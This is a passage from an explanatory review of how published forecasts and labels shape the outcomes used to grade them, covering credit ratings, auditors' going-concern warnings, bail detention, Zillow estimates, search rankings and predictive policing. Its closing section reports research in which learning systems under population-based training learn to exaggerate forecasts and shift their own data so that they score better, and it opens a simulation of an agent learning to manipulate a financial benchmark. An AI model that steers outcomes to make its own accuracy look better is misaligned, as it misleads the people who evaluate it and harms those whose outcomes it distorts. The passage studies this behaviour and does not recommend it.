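Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, used the same event to test whether investors still rely on ratings. Upgraded bonds gained value, and upgraded borrowers paid less interest on new ones. Regulation could explain some of this, since banks and insurers can hold less capital against higher-rated bonds. But interest rates fell most for bonds held by many private individuals, who face no such rules. Cornaggia and colleagues concluded that ratings matter to investors and borrowers even apart from regulation.

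The main threat to these results is that Moody's did not pick the upgraded borrowers at random. The country was coming out of a deep recession, and the upgraded places might have recovered faster anyway. Adelino and colleagues found that jobs and income moved similarly in both groups for two years before the recalibration, separated in the year it happened, and moved together again two years later. This is reassuring, but two years is a short period, and a 10% difference in wages is a lot to attribute to an upgrade of half a notch. The result for interest rates is easier to believe because there are fewer steps between a rating and the price of a bond.

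Other researchers have questioned what investors were reacting to. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* points out that Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and had published the algorithm before applying it, so investors could have worked out most bonds' new ratings in advance and learned little when they arrived. The paper interprets their reaction as fixation on the rating itself. By contrast, Benson and Marks (2022), in *The interest cost of split-rated municipal bonds before and after Moody's recalibration*, argue that the change helped investors compare the two agencies' ratings. Investors had previously ignored S&P's rating when it was the lower of the two, but they began to take it into account because similar grades from Moody's and S&P now meant similar risks.

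The disagreement affects how far the result applies elsewhere. If investors fixate on the grade, almost any influence on it will change what borrowers pay. If they were responding to better comparability, an unexplained change in one borrower's rating might have less effect. Under either explanation, the borrowers' interest costs fell even though the borrowers themselves had not changed.

Under Manso's theory, the higher ratings should become more accurate as credit gets cheaper, but that is less clear here because cheaper credit can also lead to more borrowing. A county that borrows $100 million at 2.8% pays $2.8 million a year in interest. If it instead borrows 22% more at 2.4%, it pays about $2.9 million and has more debt to repay. Adelino and colleagues measured borrowing and jobs, not defaults, so their results do not show whether the upgraded borrowers became safer or riskier.

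*The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* (Gillette, Samuels and Zhou, 2021) studied the same recalibration, which raised the ratings of over 18,000 municipal entities, and found that upgraded municipalities disclosed significantly less afterwards. An agency or a model that rated them later would have had less evidence. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?* (Cunha, Ferreira and Silva, 2022) found that governing parties gained votes after upgrades, partly because local governments could borrow more and partly because voters thought better of them.

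### An auditor's warning

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the next twelve months. In the United States, public companies must disclose this opinion in their annual filings. Lenders may then cut off credit or charge more for it, and customers may leave, so the warning could contribute to the bankruptcy it predicts.

In *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions*, Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016) named two possible reasons why companies fail more often after an auditor's warning. The first, prediction, is that auditors know things outsiders don't, and the second, inducement, is that the warning itself causes failures. Three of these researchers later worked on *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), which estimates inducement from 20,773 annual observations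 of US public companies between 2000 and 2014.

| | Companies | Bankrupt within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a going-concern opinion | 1,535 | 282 | 18.4% |
| Without one | 19,238 | 240 | 1.2% |

The gap is 17 percentage points. Some of it reflects public information, since auditors warn companies whose accounts already look bad. Papakostas and colleagues controlled for this with about twenty variables, including debt, cash, share price, credit rating and how many investors were betting against the shares. But auditors also read confidential documents and see how a company works from the inside. If this private information helps predict failure, warned companies would fail more often than similar-looking companies without warnings, even if nobody read the warnings.

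Comparing failure rates among the clients of strict and lenient auditors, as other researchers do with strict and lenient judges, would not isolate the effect of the warning. Companies choose their own auditors, within the limits of independence rules, and a company that expects trouble may look for a lenient one.

We can't tell from bankruptcy rates alone how many failures auditors' warnings cause. Suppose 1,000 companies have identical public accounts. Auditors issue warnings about 100 of them, and 20 of those go bankrupt. Of the other 900, 18 go bankrupt, or 2%. If the auditors knew nothing beyond the accounts, about 2 of the 100 companies would have failed anyway, and the warnings caused the other 18 failures. But the data would look the same if the auditors had used private information to pick out companies with a 17% chance of failing. In that case, about 17 would have failed anyway,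 and the warnings caused only about 3 failures.

Papakostas and colleagues therefore estimated inducement separately for different assumptions about how much auditors know. They represent an auditor's private information about a company by a number u, which is positive if the news is bad. For companies with given public characteristics, the model has three probabilities:

P(the auditor issues a warning) = Φ(g + u)

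P(the company fails after a warning) = Φ(b₁ + u)

P(the company fails without a warning) = Φ(b₀ + u)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The unknowns are g, b₁ and b₀. For each kind of company, the data give three independent proportions: warned and failed, warned and survived, and failed without a warning. A researcher has to assume how widely u varies, because no amount of data on opinions and bankruptcies can determine it. A computer can then use the three proportions to solve for the three unknowns. Inducement is the difference that a warning makes to the chance of failure, averaged over all values of u.

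The table gives results for three bell-shaped distributions of u with different standard deviations (σ). For each σ, the second column shows what a company's 2% chance of failure becomes after private news that is one standard deviation worse.

| Assumed σ | A 2% risk after bad private news | Average increase in the chance of bankruptcy from a warning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 10.0 points | 7.1 to 12.9 |
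| 0.5 | 6% | 4.1 points | 2.7 to 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.7 points | 0.4 to 1.1 |

The more the auditors know, the more of the gap is due to prediction. Under a skewed distribution in which most private news is bad, the estimate falls to 0.3 points. The highest estimate is over thirty times the lowest. Papakostas and colleagues also report ratios, which range from 1.5 to 111, but these are hard to interpret because very safe companies dominate the average. For Apple in 2001, under the second assumption, a warning would have raised the chance of bankruptcy from about 0.1% to 2.4%, which is a large ratio but an increase of only about 2.3 percentage points.

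Subtracting these figures from the 17-point gap would not show how much of it is prediction, because the figures average over every company in the data, including thousands like Apple that no auditor would have warned. The effect was largest for big, heavily indebted companies with a credit rating from S&P. For them, a warning raised the chance of bankruptcy from 7.3% to 19.3% under the second assumption. Under another assumption, that auditors rarely have private news but it is very important when they do, the chance rose from 7.5% to 15.1%. So for these companies, inducement could account for half or more of the failures that follow a warning given without private information.

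Loan contracts often raise a borrower's interest rate after a going-concern opinion, which hurts companies with a lot of debt. S&P also tends to downgrade companies after such an opinion, so the auditor's label often changes the rating agency's, and both make borrowing more expensive.

An older method, the bivariate probit, can be used to estimate which row of the table is closest to the truth. It assumes a bell curve for private information and a simple linear form for everything else. It gives a correlation of 0.42 between the parts of the warning and the bankruptcy that public information doesn't explain. Under the conversion formula that Papakostas and colleagues use for most of the paper, this corresponds to a σ of about 0.85, which would put inducement between 0.7 and 4.1 points. (In one comparison they use a different formula and get 0.49.) But in their simulations, the method was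 unstable in samples of roughly this size, so its estimate is weak evidence for any particular row.

They conclude that there is evidence for inducement under plausible assumptions. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and even its existence is less certain than the table suggests. Their method assumes that a warning can never make bankruptcy less likely, which they consider uncontroversial. This means the estimates could not be negative, so it isn't surprising that none of the intervals includes zero. When they dropped this assumption and used the older method, some companies had negative estimates. They regard these as unreasonable, but a warning might sometimes save a company by frightening its owners into raising money.

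*Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* later found that companies warned by their auditors were more likely to go bankrupt than other distressed companies. The difference was greater around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that tightened corporate governance after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but not during the global financial crisis. The comparison does not rule out that auditors used private information to identify the companies in the worst condition. The change over time suggests that the strength of inducement may depend on how people regard auditors at the time, but it could also mean that auditors became better at predicting.

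### Bail and conviction

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or magistrate usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and how much bail she must pay. If she can't pay, she stays in jail. Comparing the conviction rates of jailed and released defendants would be misleading because judges set higher bail in more serious cases.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, avoided this problem by using the fact that courts assign bail judges almost at random and some judges are stricter than others. Their data covered more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the article, *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018).

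Suppose courts assign defendants to judges at random, and strict judges detain 50 of every 100 defendants while lenient judges detain 40. The two groups of defendants should otherwise be alike. If courts eventually convict 1.4 more people per 100 in the strict judges' group, those extra convictions must come from the 10 people whom only strict judges would detain. For those 10, detention raised the chance of conviction by 1.4/10, or 14 percentage points.

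The numbers in that example are invented, except for the 14 points, which is the actual estimate. Splinter's *Study*, a news report, quotes the main result that release before trial reduces the probability of a guilty verdict or plea by 14.0 percentage points, and the probability of a guilty plea by 10.8. Pleas therefore account for more than three quarters of the effect. A defendant in jail may plead guilty because the deal lets her leave immediately. She may also have lost her job already, and so have less to protect by fighting the charge.

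Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, studied Philadelphia alone and found a smaller effect. The city is well suited to a natural experiment. Six magistrates work five days on and five days off, rotating through the day, evening and night shifts, and hearings last a minute or two. The magistrate who sets bail has almost no other role in the case, and the magistrates' schedule doesn't match that of the trial judges. Many defendants stayed in jail over small sums. When bail was $500 or less, only 51% paid the $50 deposit within three days.

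In Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice*, detention raises the chance of conviction by 6.2 points, from an average of 49%, and guilty pleas account for 4.7 of those points. The 6.2-point effect is less than half of Dobbie and colleagues' estimate, although most of their data came from the same city in a similar period. One likely reason is the calculation's assumption that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would. That assumption fails if a magistrate is lenient on shoplifting but strict on robbery. The 10 people in the example would then be the net result of larger numbers moving in both directions, and dividing by 10 would give the wrong answer. Stevenson's method lets a magistrate's strictness depend on the type of case. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *How Causal Analysis Confirmed Impact of Cash Bail on Verdicts* reports that people who couldn't post bail were 34% more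 likely to be found guilty, a larger effect than Stevenson's 6.2 points, which is an increase of 13%.

All the estimates that use differences between judges apply only to marginal defendants, whom some judges would release and others would detain. Dobbie and Yang (2021) say this of their own work. Someone accused of murder, whom every judge would detain, doesn't affect the result. Albright (2025) warns that such estimates may not apply to reforms that end money bail for large numbers of people. The same warning applies to a risk score that changes detention decisions across a whole city.

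Detention can't change whether a defendant committed the offence she is already charged with, so the extra convictions change only the label. They don't necessarily make it less accurate. Stevenson found that the extra guilty pleas come mainly from people who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped, and some of those people may be guilty. She also notes that a defendant in jail has less opportunity to threaten witnesses or destroy evidence. We can't tell from conviction records how many of the extra convictions are correct.

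### Grading a risk score on convictions

Suppose a company sells courts a score that is meant to predict conviction, and bail judges use it to decide whom to detain. The company later checks the score against what happened. (A score that predicts new arrests has other problems, because arrests depend on where the police look.)

Even if the score were worthless, it could appear to predict convictions. For example, it might flag 1,000 defendants and leave 1,000 others unflagged, when courts would convict half of each group if judges released everyone. But the judges detain the flagged defendants and release the rest. If detention raises the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, courts convict 64% of the flagged group and 50% of the others. With Stevenson's estimate of 6.2 points, they convict 56.2% of the flagged group. In both cases, the company could truthfully report that flagged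 defendants were more likely to be convicted.

Detaining flagged defendants would make a useful score look better than it is. If courts would convict 60% of flagged defendants and 40% of the others when no one is detained, detaining the flagged group would raise its conviction rate to 74% and widen the gap between the groups from 20 points to 34.

The Brier score also improves. With the worthless score, forecasting 50% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.25 if nobody were detained. After detention, forecasts of 64% and 50% give 0.240. This gain of 0.01 required no forecasting ability, but it is about two fifths of the gain Turtel and colleagues achieved by training their model to forecast Polymarket questions. With Stevenson's estimate, the gain is only 0.002.

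These figures assume that judges always follow the score and would otherwise have released everyone. In practice, judges would have detained many flagged defendants anyway and would ignore some flags. The distortion is the effect of detention multiplied by the share of flagged defendants whom judges detain because of the score. If that share is one in five, the conviction rate of the flagged group rises by 2.8 points, or by 1.2 with Stevenson's estimate. An evaluator needs to know both this share and the effect of detention, but a record of scores and convictions contains neither.

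The results on scoring rules give a limit on the incentive to exaggerate. If each extra point on the score raises the chance of detention by at most one point, it raises the chance of conviction by at most 0.14 points. The forecast with the best expected squared error then differs from the true probability by at most 7 points, or about 3 with Stevenson's estimate. In the simple rating model, retraining would still settle down with feedback this weak. But the limit does not apply if judges detain everyone above a fixed cut-off, because a tiny change in the score can then move a defendant's chance of conviction by the full 14 points.

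Researchers can measure the distortion when judges are assigned at random. If defendants with the same score are convicted more often under a strict judge, the difference reflects detention rather than the score's accuracy. This method requires many cases and judges who differ in strictness, and it covers only defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release.

### Where inducement would distort a model's accuracy

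| Study | What changed | Effect | What the effect changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelino and colleagues | A rating rises by half a notch | Interest rates fall by 0.4 points and borrowing rises by 22% | Borrowers' finances, with an unknown effect on defaults |
| Papakostas and colleagues | An auditor issues a warning | The chance of bankruptcy rises by 0.3 to 10 points on average | Whether the company survives |
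| Dobbie and colleagues | A judge detains a defendant | The chance of conviction rises by 14 points | The verdict, but not whether she did it |
| Stevenson | The same | The chance of conviction rises by 6 points | The same |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a rise of 0.4 points is large for an interest rate but barely noticeable for a conviction rate. A model's measured accuracy depends on how much the label changes the outcome that the evaluator checks.

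The case is strongest for courts because several studies found an effect, random assignment makes the cause fairly clear, and even the smaller estimate could make a useless score look slightly informative if judges followed it closely.

For audit opinions, the distortion could be larger or close to nothing. Suppose a model had issued the same 1,535 warnings as the auditors, with the same consequences. Its precision would have been 18.4%, and it would have caught 54% of all the bankruptcies. If the warnings caused half of the 282 bankruptcies that followed them, then without publication its precision would have been 9.2% and it would have caught 37%. If the warnings caused a tenth of those bankruptcies, the figures would have been 16.5% and 51%. It is not clear from existing estimates which share is closer to the truth.

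Self-fulfilling warnings raise precision but can worsen the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities. For the most affected group of companies, a warning raised the chance of bankruptcy from 7.3% to 19.3%, which is closer to 50% and so harder to predict. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected squared error would rise from 0.07 to 0.16. Rewarding a model for precision would therefore encourage self-fulfilling warnings about rare events, while rewarding it for low squared error would usually discourage them.

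The studies of municipal ratings did not measure defaults, so they provide little evidence that inducement would distort a model that predicts defaults. It would distort a model that predicts borrowing costs, because a half-notch change in the rating lowered the average interest rate by about a seventh even though the borrowers had not changed. A model that predicts the ratings themselves would have had another problem in 2010, when Moody's adopted a different scale and many correct answers changed in four weeks as a result.

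An AI system's influence would normally be smaller than any of these effects, because its forecast first has to change what the institution does. If a forecast raised the chance of a going-concern opinion by 10 percentage points, and the opinion raised the chance of bankruptcy by 4 points, the forecast would raise the chance of bankruptcy by 0.4 points this way. A public forecast could also reach lenders directly, but it would lack the legal force of an audit opinion, which companies must disclose and which can trigger terms in loan contracts. But a widely used model could affect thousands of companies at once, while one auditor warns a few clients a year.

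## Observations of prediction systems in use

Changes in ratings and bail decisions show how much a human institution can affect the outcomes that appear in its records. Researchers have also measured the influence of algorithms already in use in search engines, a website that estimates house prices, and software that directs police patrols. Each system's output can affect the clicks, sale prices or crime records that developers use to grade or retrain it.

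### A measure of a firm's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give a formal definition of performative power, or how much a firm can change people's behaviour or data through its algorithm. Let z(u) be the current data on a person or company u, and z_f(u) the data that would appear if the firm switched to algorithm f. Then

P = the maximum, over all available f, of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

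where dist is a measure of how far apart two data points are. An investigator has to decide whom to include, which data to compare and which algorithms the firm could plausibly use. She doesn't need to know how the algorithm works or what the firm wants. Because P is a maximum, measuring the effect of any one change gives a lower limit on it.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a developer who simply trains on existing data gets a performative risk at most 4L_zP above the lowest possible. Suppose a firm publishes forecasts of credit rating downgrades, and switching models could change the result for at most one company in 100, so P = 0.01. For yes/no outcomes and squared error, L_z is 1, so steering outcomes could improve the Brier score by at most 0.04. This limit is not very reassuring, because it exceeds the 0.025 improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training their model on Polymarket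 questions. The limit would rule out a gain of that size from steering alone only if the firm could change the result for fewer than one company in 160.

Competition can reduce performative power. In one of the paper's models, two firms that offer the same service have no power, because people go to whichever firm demands less of them. But firms that each have little power can have a lot if they act together. The same might be true of forecasting companies that build their products on the same language model and so make similar forecasts.

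Hardt and colleagues point out that power in this sense does not by itself imply harm, so a claim of harm needs a further argument.

### Moving a search result down one place

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites in its search results and displaying its own service prominently. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its results.

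Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this in *An engine not a camera*, whose title comes from MacKenzie's book. They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers used between September 2023 and January 2024. Whenever a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random and displayed the results, all in about 40 milliseconds, too quickly for people to notice. It sometimes left the page unchanged, sometimes swapped two results, and sometimes hid the advertisements and shopping boxes. If someone repeated a search, the extension used the same arrangement. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

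The researchers discarded each volunteer's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. They also removed searches where the extension could not reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

Google's first result normally got 43% of the clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points. The effect was larger on the few pages with shopping boxes, where moving the first result down one place and adding boxes and advertisements above it reduced its clicks by 66%.

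In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks. A developer who retrained the ranking on clicks would therefore find support for almost any order she had already chosen, so each of these rankings was close to performatively stable. There was still some evidence that Google's own order was better, because its first choice got more clicks at the top than its second or third choice did when the extension moved them there. The random swaps were necessary to separate the merit of a result from the effect of its position.

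The researchers personally invited volunteers they trusted, so the sample may not be typical. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a move of two places. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions to occasional changes. If Google made its results worse for months, people might scroll further down or use another search engine.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt estimate the effect on a website's total traffic by multiplying the effect on clicks by the share of visits it applies to. Suppose 80% of a site's visitors come from Google search, 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two positions, and rearranging the results page would remove 53% of that group. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. The same calculation works for forecasts that reach an institution. If a rating agency's analysts read an AI system's forecast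 in 20% of cases, and reading it changes their decision in 10% of those, the forecasts change 2% of all ratings.

### House prices

Zillow, a US property website, publishes estimates, called Zestimates, of the market value of more than 110 million homes. When a home sells, Zillow judges the estimate's accuracy by the sale price. *What is a Zestimate?* says the estimate is meant to "track the market, not drive it".

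It is hard to tell whether Zillow's estimates drive the housing market, because a good house will have both a high estimate and a high price. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) used three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019. Each change suddenly shifted the estimates of most homes, although nothing had happened to the homes. They collected data from Zillow's pages on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks for two years, so they knew which estimates people had seen. Zillow's own charts of past estimates don't reliably show this, because the company sometimes recalculates them with a newer algorithm.

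When the estimate was 1% higher before a home went on the market, the seller asked for 0.73% more. In a narrower sample, limited to within about a month of each change, the figure was 0.58%. Buyers also paid 0.08% more at a given asking price when the estimate was 1% higher, in a sample of 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh.

The second effect looks small, but it excludes any influence through the asking price. In the same data, a 1% higher asking price went with a 0.94% higher sale price. This is only a correlation, since better houses have higher asking prices. If it were entirely causal, a 1% higher estimate would raise the sale price by about 0.7%, so the true figure probably lies between 0.08% and 0.7%.

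The difference affects Zillow's measured accuracy. Suppose a home would sell for $500,000 if no estimate existed, and Zillow publishes an estimate of $550,000 before the owner lists the home.

| Effect of a 1% higher estimate on the sale price | Sale price | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | 10% |
| 0.08% | $504,000 | 9.1% |
| 0.7% | $535,000 | 2.8% |

In the last row, the buyer pays $35,000 more because of Zillow's mistake, and the mistake almost disappears from Zillow's record. An inspector who checked the sale documents would find nothing wrong, because the buyer did pay $535,000.

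Once a home is on the market, Zillow uses the asking price to update its estimate. Zillow has reported a median error of 1.9% for listed homes and 7.0% for homes off the market. According to journalism quoted in Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow’s price estimates are* (2024), the company calculates the 7.0% figure from a hidden estimate that ignores the asking price. In Austin, about 94% of homes sold for within 10% of the last public estimate, compared with 66% for the hidden one.

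Much of this gap is legitimate. A seller may know about a new kitchen that isn't in any public record, and the asking price gives the algorithm that information. But the asking price also reflects the earlier estimate, so the algorithm is partly learning from its own previous output. The hidden estimate isn't a clean test either, because the seller could see Zillow's public estimate before choosing an asking price, and a similar error in both estimates may have affected the final sale price.

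Fu and colleagues also asked whether such errors could build up into a housing bubble. They simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised all the estimates by an average of 20%. Prices rose at first but returned to normal within about 60 weeks. Each step in the chain passed on only part of the error, so the error shrank, much as it does in the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues. The algorithm also averages over many homes, which cancels out individual errors. In real data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, unusual price movements in particular zip codes faded within a few months.

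This is good evidence against a lasting bubble, though the simulation assumes that every home has a normal price that estimates can't change. It is weaker evidence that Zillow's accuracy figures are reliable, because a sale price influenced by an estimate enters those figures when the home sells and stays there even if prices later return to normal.

Yu (2020) examined 120,482 home sales in the Philadelphia area and found that prices responded to changes in Zillow's estimate that had nothing to do with the home. The effect may be beneficial overall. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* found that the estimates increased both sellers' profits and buyers' gains, because sellers who were more certain of their home's value could wait for a buyer who really wanted it. People in poor neighbourhoods had less information to begin with, so they benefited most, even though the estimates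 were less accurate there.

### Patrols and the records they create

A crime record is an institutional label that can differ from the underlying fact of whether someone committed an offence, unlike a sale price, which is whatever two people agree on. Many offences never enter the record, and where officers patrol partly determines which ones do.

PredPol, a company founded in 2012, sold software that divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and marks those with the highest predicted risk for each police shift. The published version of its algorithm calculates the expected rate of crime in square n at time t as

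λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − t_i)),

where μ_n is the square's usual rate and the sum runs over past crimes at times t_i. Each recorded crime adds to the forecast, and its contribution fades with time. The constant θ sets how much a crime adds in total, and ω sets how fast the addition fades. A patrol that records an offence therefore makes it more likely that the software will send another patrol to the same square.

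In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California, and found that it would have sent patrols disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The records already contained about 200 times more drug arrests in some areas than in others, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if the extra patrols led to more recorded crime in the places the algorithm chose.

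Whether such a loop gets out of control depends on how offences enter the record. Suppose two identical districts each have ten offences a week. District A starts with 11 records and district B with 10, and the software sends each week's patrol to the district with more records.

| How offences enter the record | A and B after one week | A and B after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols record all ten where they go, and nobody else reports any | 21 and 10 | 111 and 10 |
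| Residents report eight in each district, and the patrol finds the other two where it goes | 21 and 18 | 111 and 90 |
| The same, but the patrol also prevents half the offences where it goes | 16 and 18 | 76 and 75 |

In the first two rows, district A has more new records than B every week, so the software's forecasts appear correct even though the districts are the same. In the third row, the patrolled district has fewer new records every week, so the forecasts appear wrong, but only because the patrols are working.

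The first two rows involve a different kind of feedback from the third. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes model feedback loops, in which earlier predictions affect which cases enter the training data, from outcome feedback loops, in which they change what happens. Patrols can cause both at once, because they change the label by finding offences and the underlying fact by preventing them.

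PredPol objected that the Oakland simulation didn't describe its product. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it does not predict drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Some critics of the simulation also said that PredPol trains on crime reports instead of arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. That answers the objection about training data but not the one about drug crime. Few people call the police to report a drug deal they took part in, so drug crime is close to the first row of the table, while burglary is closer to the second or third. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions.

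### A trial in Los Angeles

In a field trial from November 2011 to January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department used the algorithm to target burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human crime analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked them.

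*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests over 510 days of the trial, counting each division's days separately. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it did not. Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on the algorithm's days in the third. However, officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days.

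The algorithm's boxes also had more crime. In two divisions, arrests per recorded crime were about the same under both methods, and in the third they were lower under the algorithm (8.5% compared with 14.9%). Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the extra arrests reflect the extra crime. Brantingham and Mohler have a financial interest in this finding as co-founders and directors of PredPol, though the random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss.

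The trial is evidence about arrests, but it doesn't test the feedback argument. It compared the algorithm with a human analyst who also used police data, so both methods could have sent officers to the wrong places. Each division alternated between the two maps at random from day to day, so any gradual distortion of the records would have affected the algorithm's forecasts on all later days, whichever map the officers received. And if patrols find crimes that nobody would have reported, they raise both recorded crimes and arrests, so the ratio of the two can hide the effect.

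In November 2019, a large US police force added two types of burglary to the data that PredPol used to choose its boxes, the areas officers were told to patrol. Officers began to receive the new boxes, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, could therefore compare boxes that the old method chose before the change, which officers were told to patrol, with boxes that it chose afterwards, which officers never heard about.

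The boxes that officers received had about 3 fewer serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring squares. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to increase, although the evidence was weaker. Racial disparities in arrests widened for both traffic incidents and serious violent crimes. For violent crimes, this was mainly because officers arrested fewer white people.

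The direction of the feedback therefore depended on the offence. A model trained on burglary would receive fewer crime records from areas where it had sent officers, while a model trained on traffic incidents might receive more and send officers back. Jabri's results support the basic mechanism in Lum and Isaac's simulation, that patrols change the records, but not the idea that the loop always reinforces itself. They also suggest that the Los Angeles trial was unlikely to find a self-reinforcing loop, the most worrying kind, because it targeted burglary and theft.

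### When records can reveal influence

Jabri had a comparison group only because PredPol kept its unused forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proved that a developer with just one model and a list of outcomes usually can't measure the model's influence. Suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance of a downgrade for every company with weak accounts and 20% for every company with strong ones, and the agency then downgrades 75% of the weak group and 25% of the strong group. The forecasts may have had a large effect or none. Companies with similar accounts all received the same forecast, so the data can't show how the agency would have rated them under a different one.

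Ordinary records can be enough to show whether forecasts affect outcomes in three situations, provided that the developer has stored every forecast along with its outcome. The simplest is when the forecasts contain some randomness, so that similar companies receive different ones. The second is when the developer publishes only a rounded forecast, such as "high risk" or "low risk". Two companies on either side of the cut-off may be almost identical, so a jump in downgrades there must come from the published label. The third is when a complicated model has quirks that are absent from the real relationship between companies' characteristics and their outcomes. If outcomes follow those quirks, the forecasts probably caused them. This last method is the riskiest for institutional labels because the developer must know that the real relationship is simpler than the model, and an agency's criteria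 can be complicated too.

All three methods assume that a forecast affects the outcome but not the features. This is reasonable for a house, because Zillow's estimate doesn't change the number of bedrooms. It is less reasonable for a company, because lenders who read a forecast may raise the company's interest rate and so change its accounts the next year.

A developer could also measure the influence of its forecasts by withholding a random selection of them. If about half of the companies would normally get a downgrade, the developer would need roughly 390 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point effect at the 5% significance level. Detecting a two-point effect would take about 9,800 in each group. Zillow and a police force have enough homes and patrols for this, but a forecaster of sovereign ratings or major court cases does not have enough cases,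 and could have a noticeable influence without being able to measure it.

Even a precise measurement of influence is little evidence of intent. If Zillow kept whichever version of its algorithm had the lowest error on actual sales, it might unknowingly pick the one that influenced prices most. Sale prices would be the same if it had picked that version on purpose, so an investigator would need to find out how the company had compared the versions and what it knew about their effects on buyers and sellers.

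## Controlled experiments with learning systems and with people

Researchers can test whether training favours influence, as it might for Zillow, by running experiments in which they control what a system can influence and how it learns.

### Keeping the version that scores best

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning system starts to change its own data to make its task easier. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the system would behave as if it didn't, even after unlimited training.

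Their first test is a small forecasting problem. In each round, the system forecasts two random numbers that average zero, so the best honest forecast for each is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round. The exaggerated forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes half of the next round's task trivial.

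Ordinary training, which adjusts the forecasts to reduce the current error, almost never led to exaggeration. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies of the system side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a method called population-based training. With a large population, the systems often learned to exaggerate, although the measure of error had not changed. Systems that happened to exaggerate had smaller errors in later rounds, so they survived.

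In a second test, an agent decides in each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The training algorithm counted only the current round's reward, so the agent should have learned not to cooperate. Population-based training again produced a lot of cooperation, even when it compared copies of the agent over a single round. An agent that cooperates in this round has usually cooperated in the last one too, so the reward used in the comparison includes the benefit of its earlier choice.

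A developer could make the same mistake with credit forecasts. Suppose she publishes forecasts from several versions of a model, each covering different companies, and keeps the version with the best score this quarter. A version whose forecasts have alarmed lenders for a year is scored on companies those forecasts have already weakened, so a short scoring period would not protect her.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose software predicts which article each reader will click. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further, and the site lost most types of reader sooner. The extra change appeared only in systems that were right more than 60% of the time, perhaps because less accurate ones couldn't exploit their influence on readers. Because the researchers built that influence into the simulation,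 the result concerns how training affects a system's use of it, not how much influence real news sites have.

### Learning to move a benchmark

A financial benchmark, such as the interest rate LIBOR, is a published figure that people use to settle contracts. It is an institutional label, and the institution often calculates it from data supplied by traders who have a financial stake in the result.

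*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market in which one trader, the manipulator, holds an outside contract whose value depends on a benchmark calculated from trades. The many other traders have no such contract and follow simple rules. The manipulator follows either a simple rule of its own or a strategy learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose actions.

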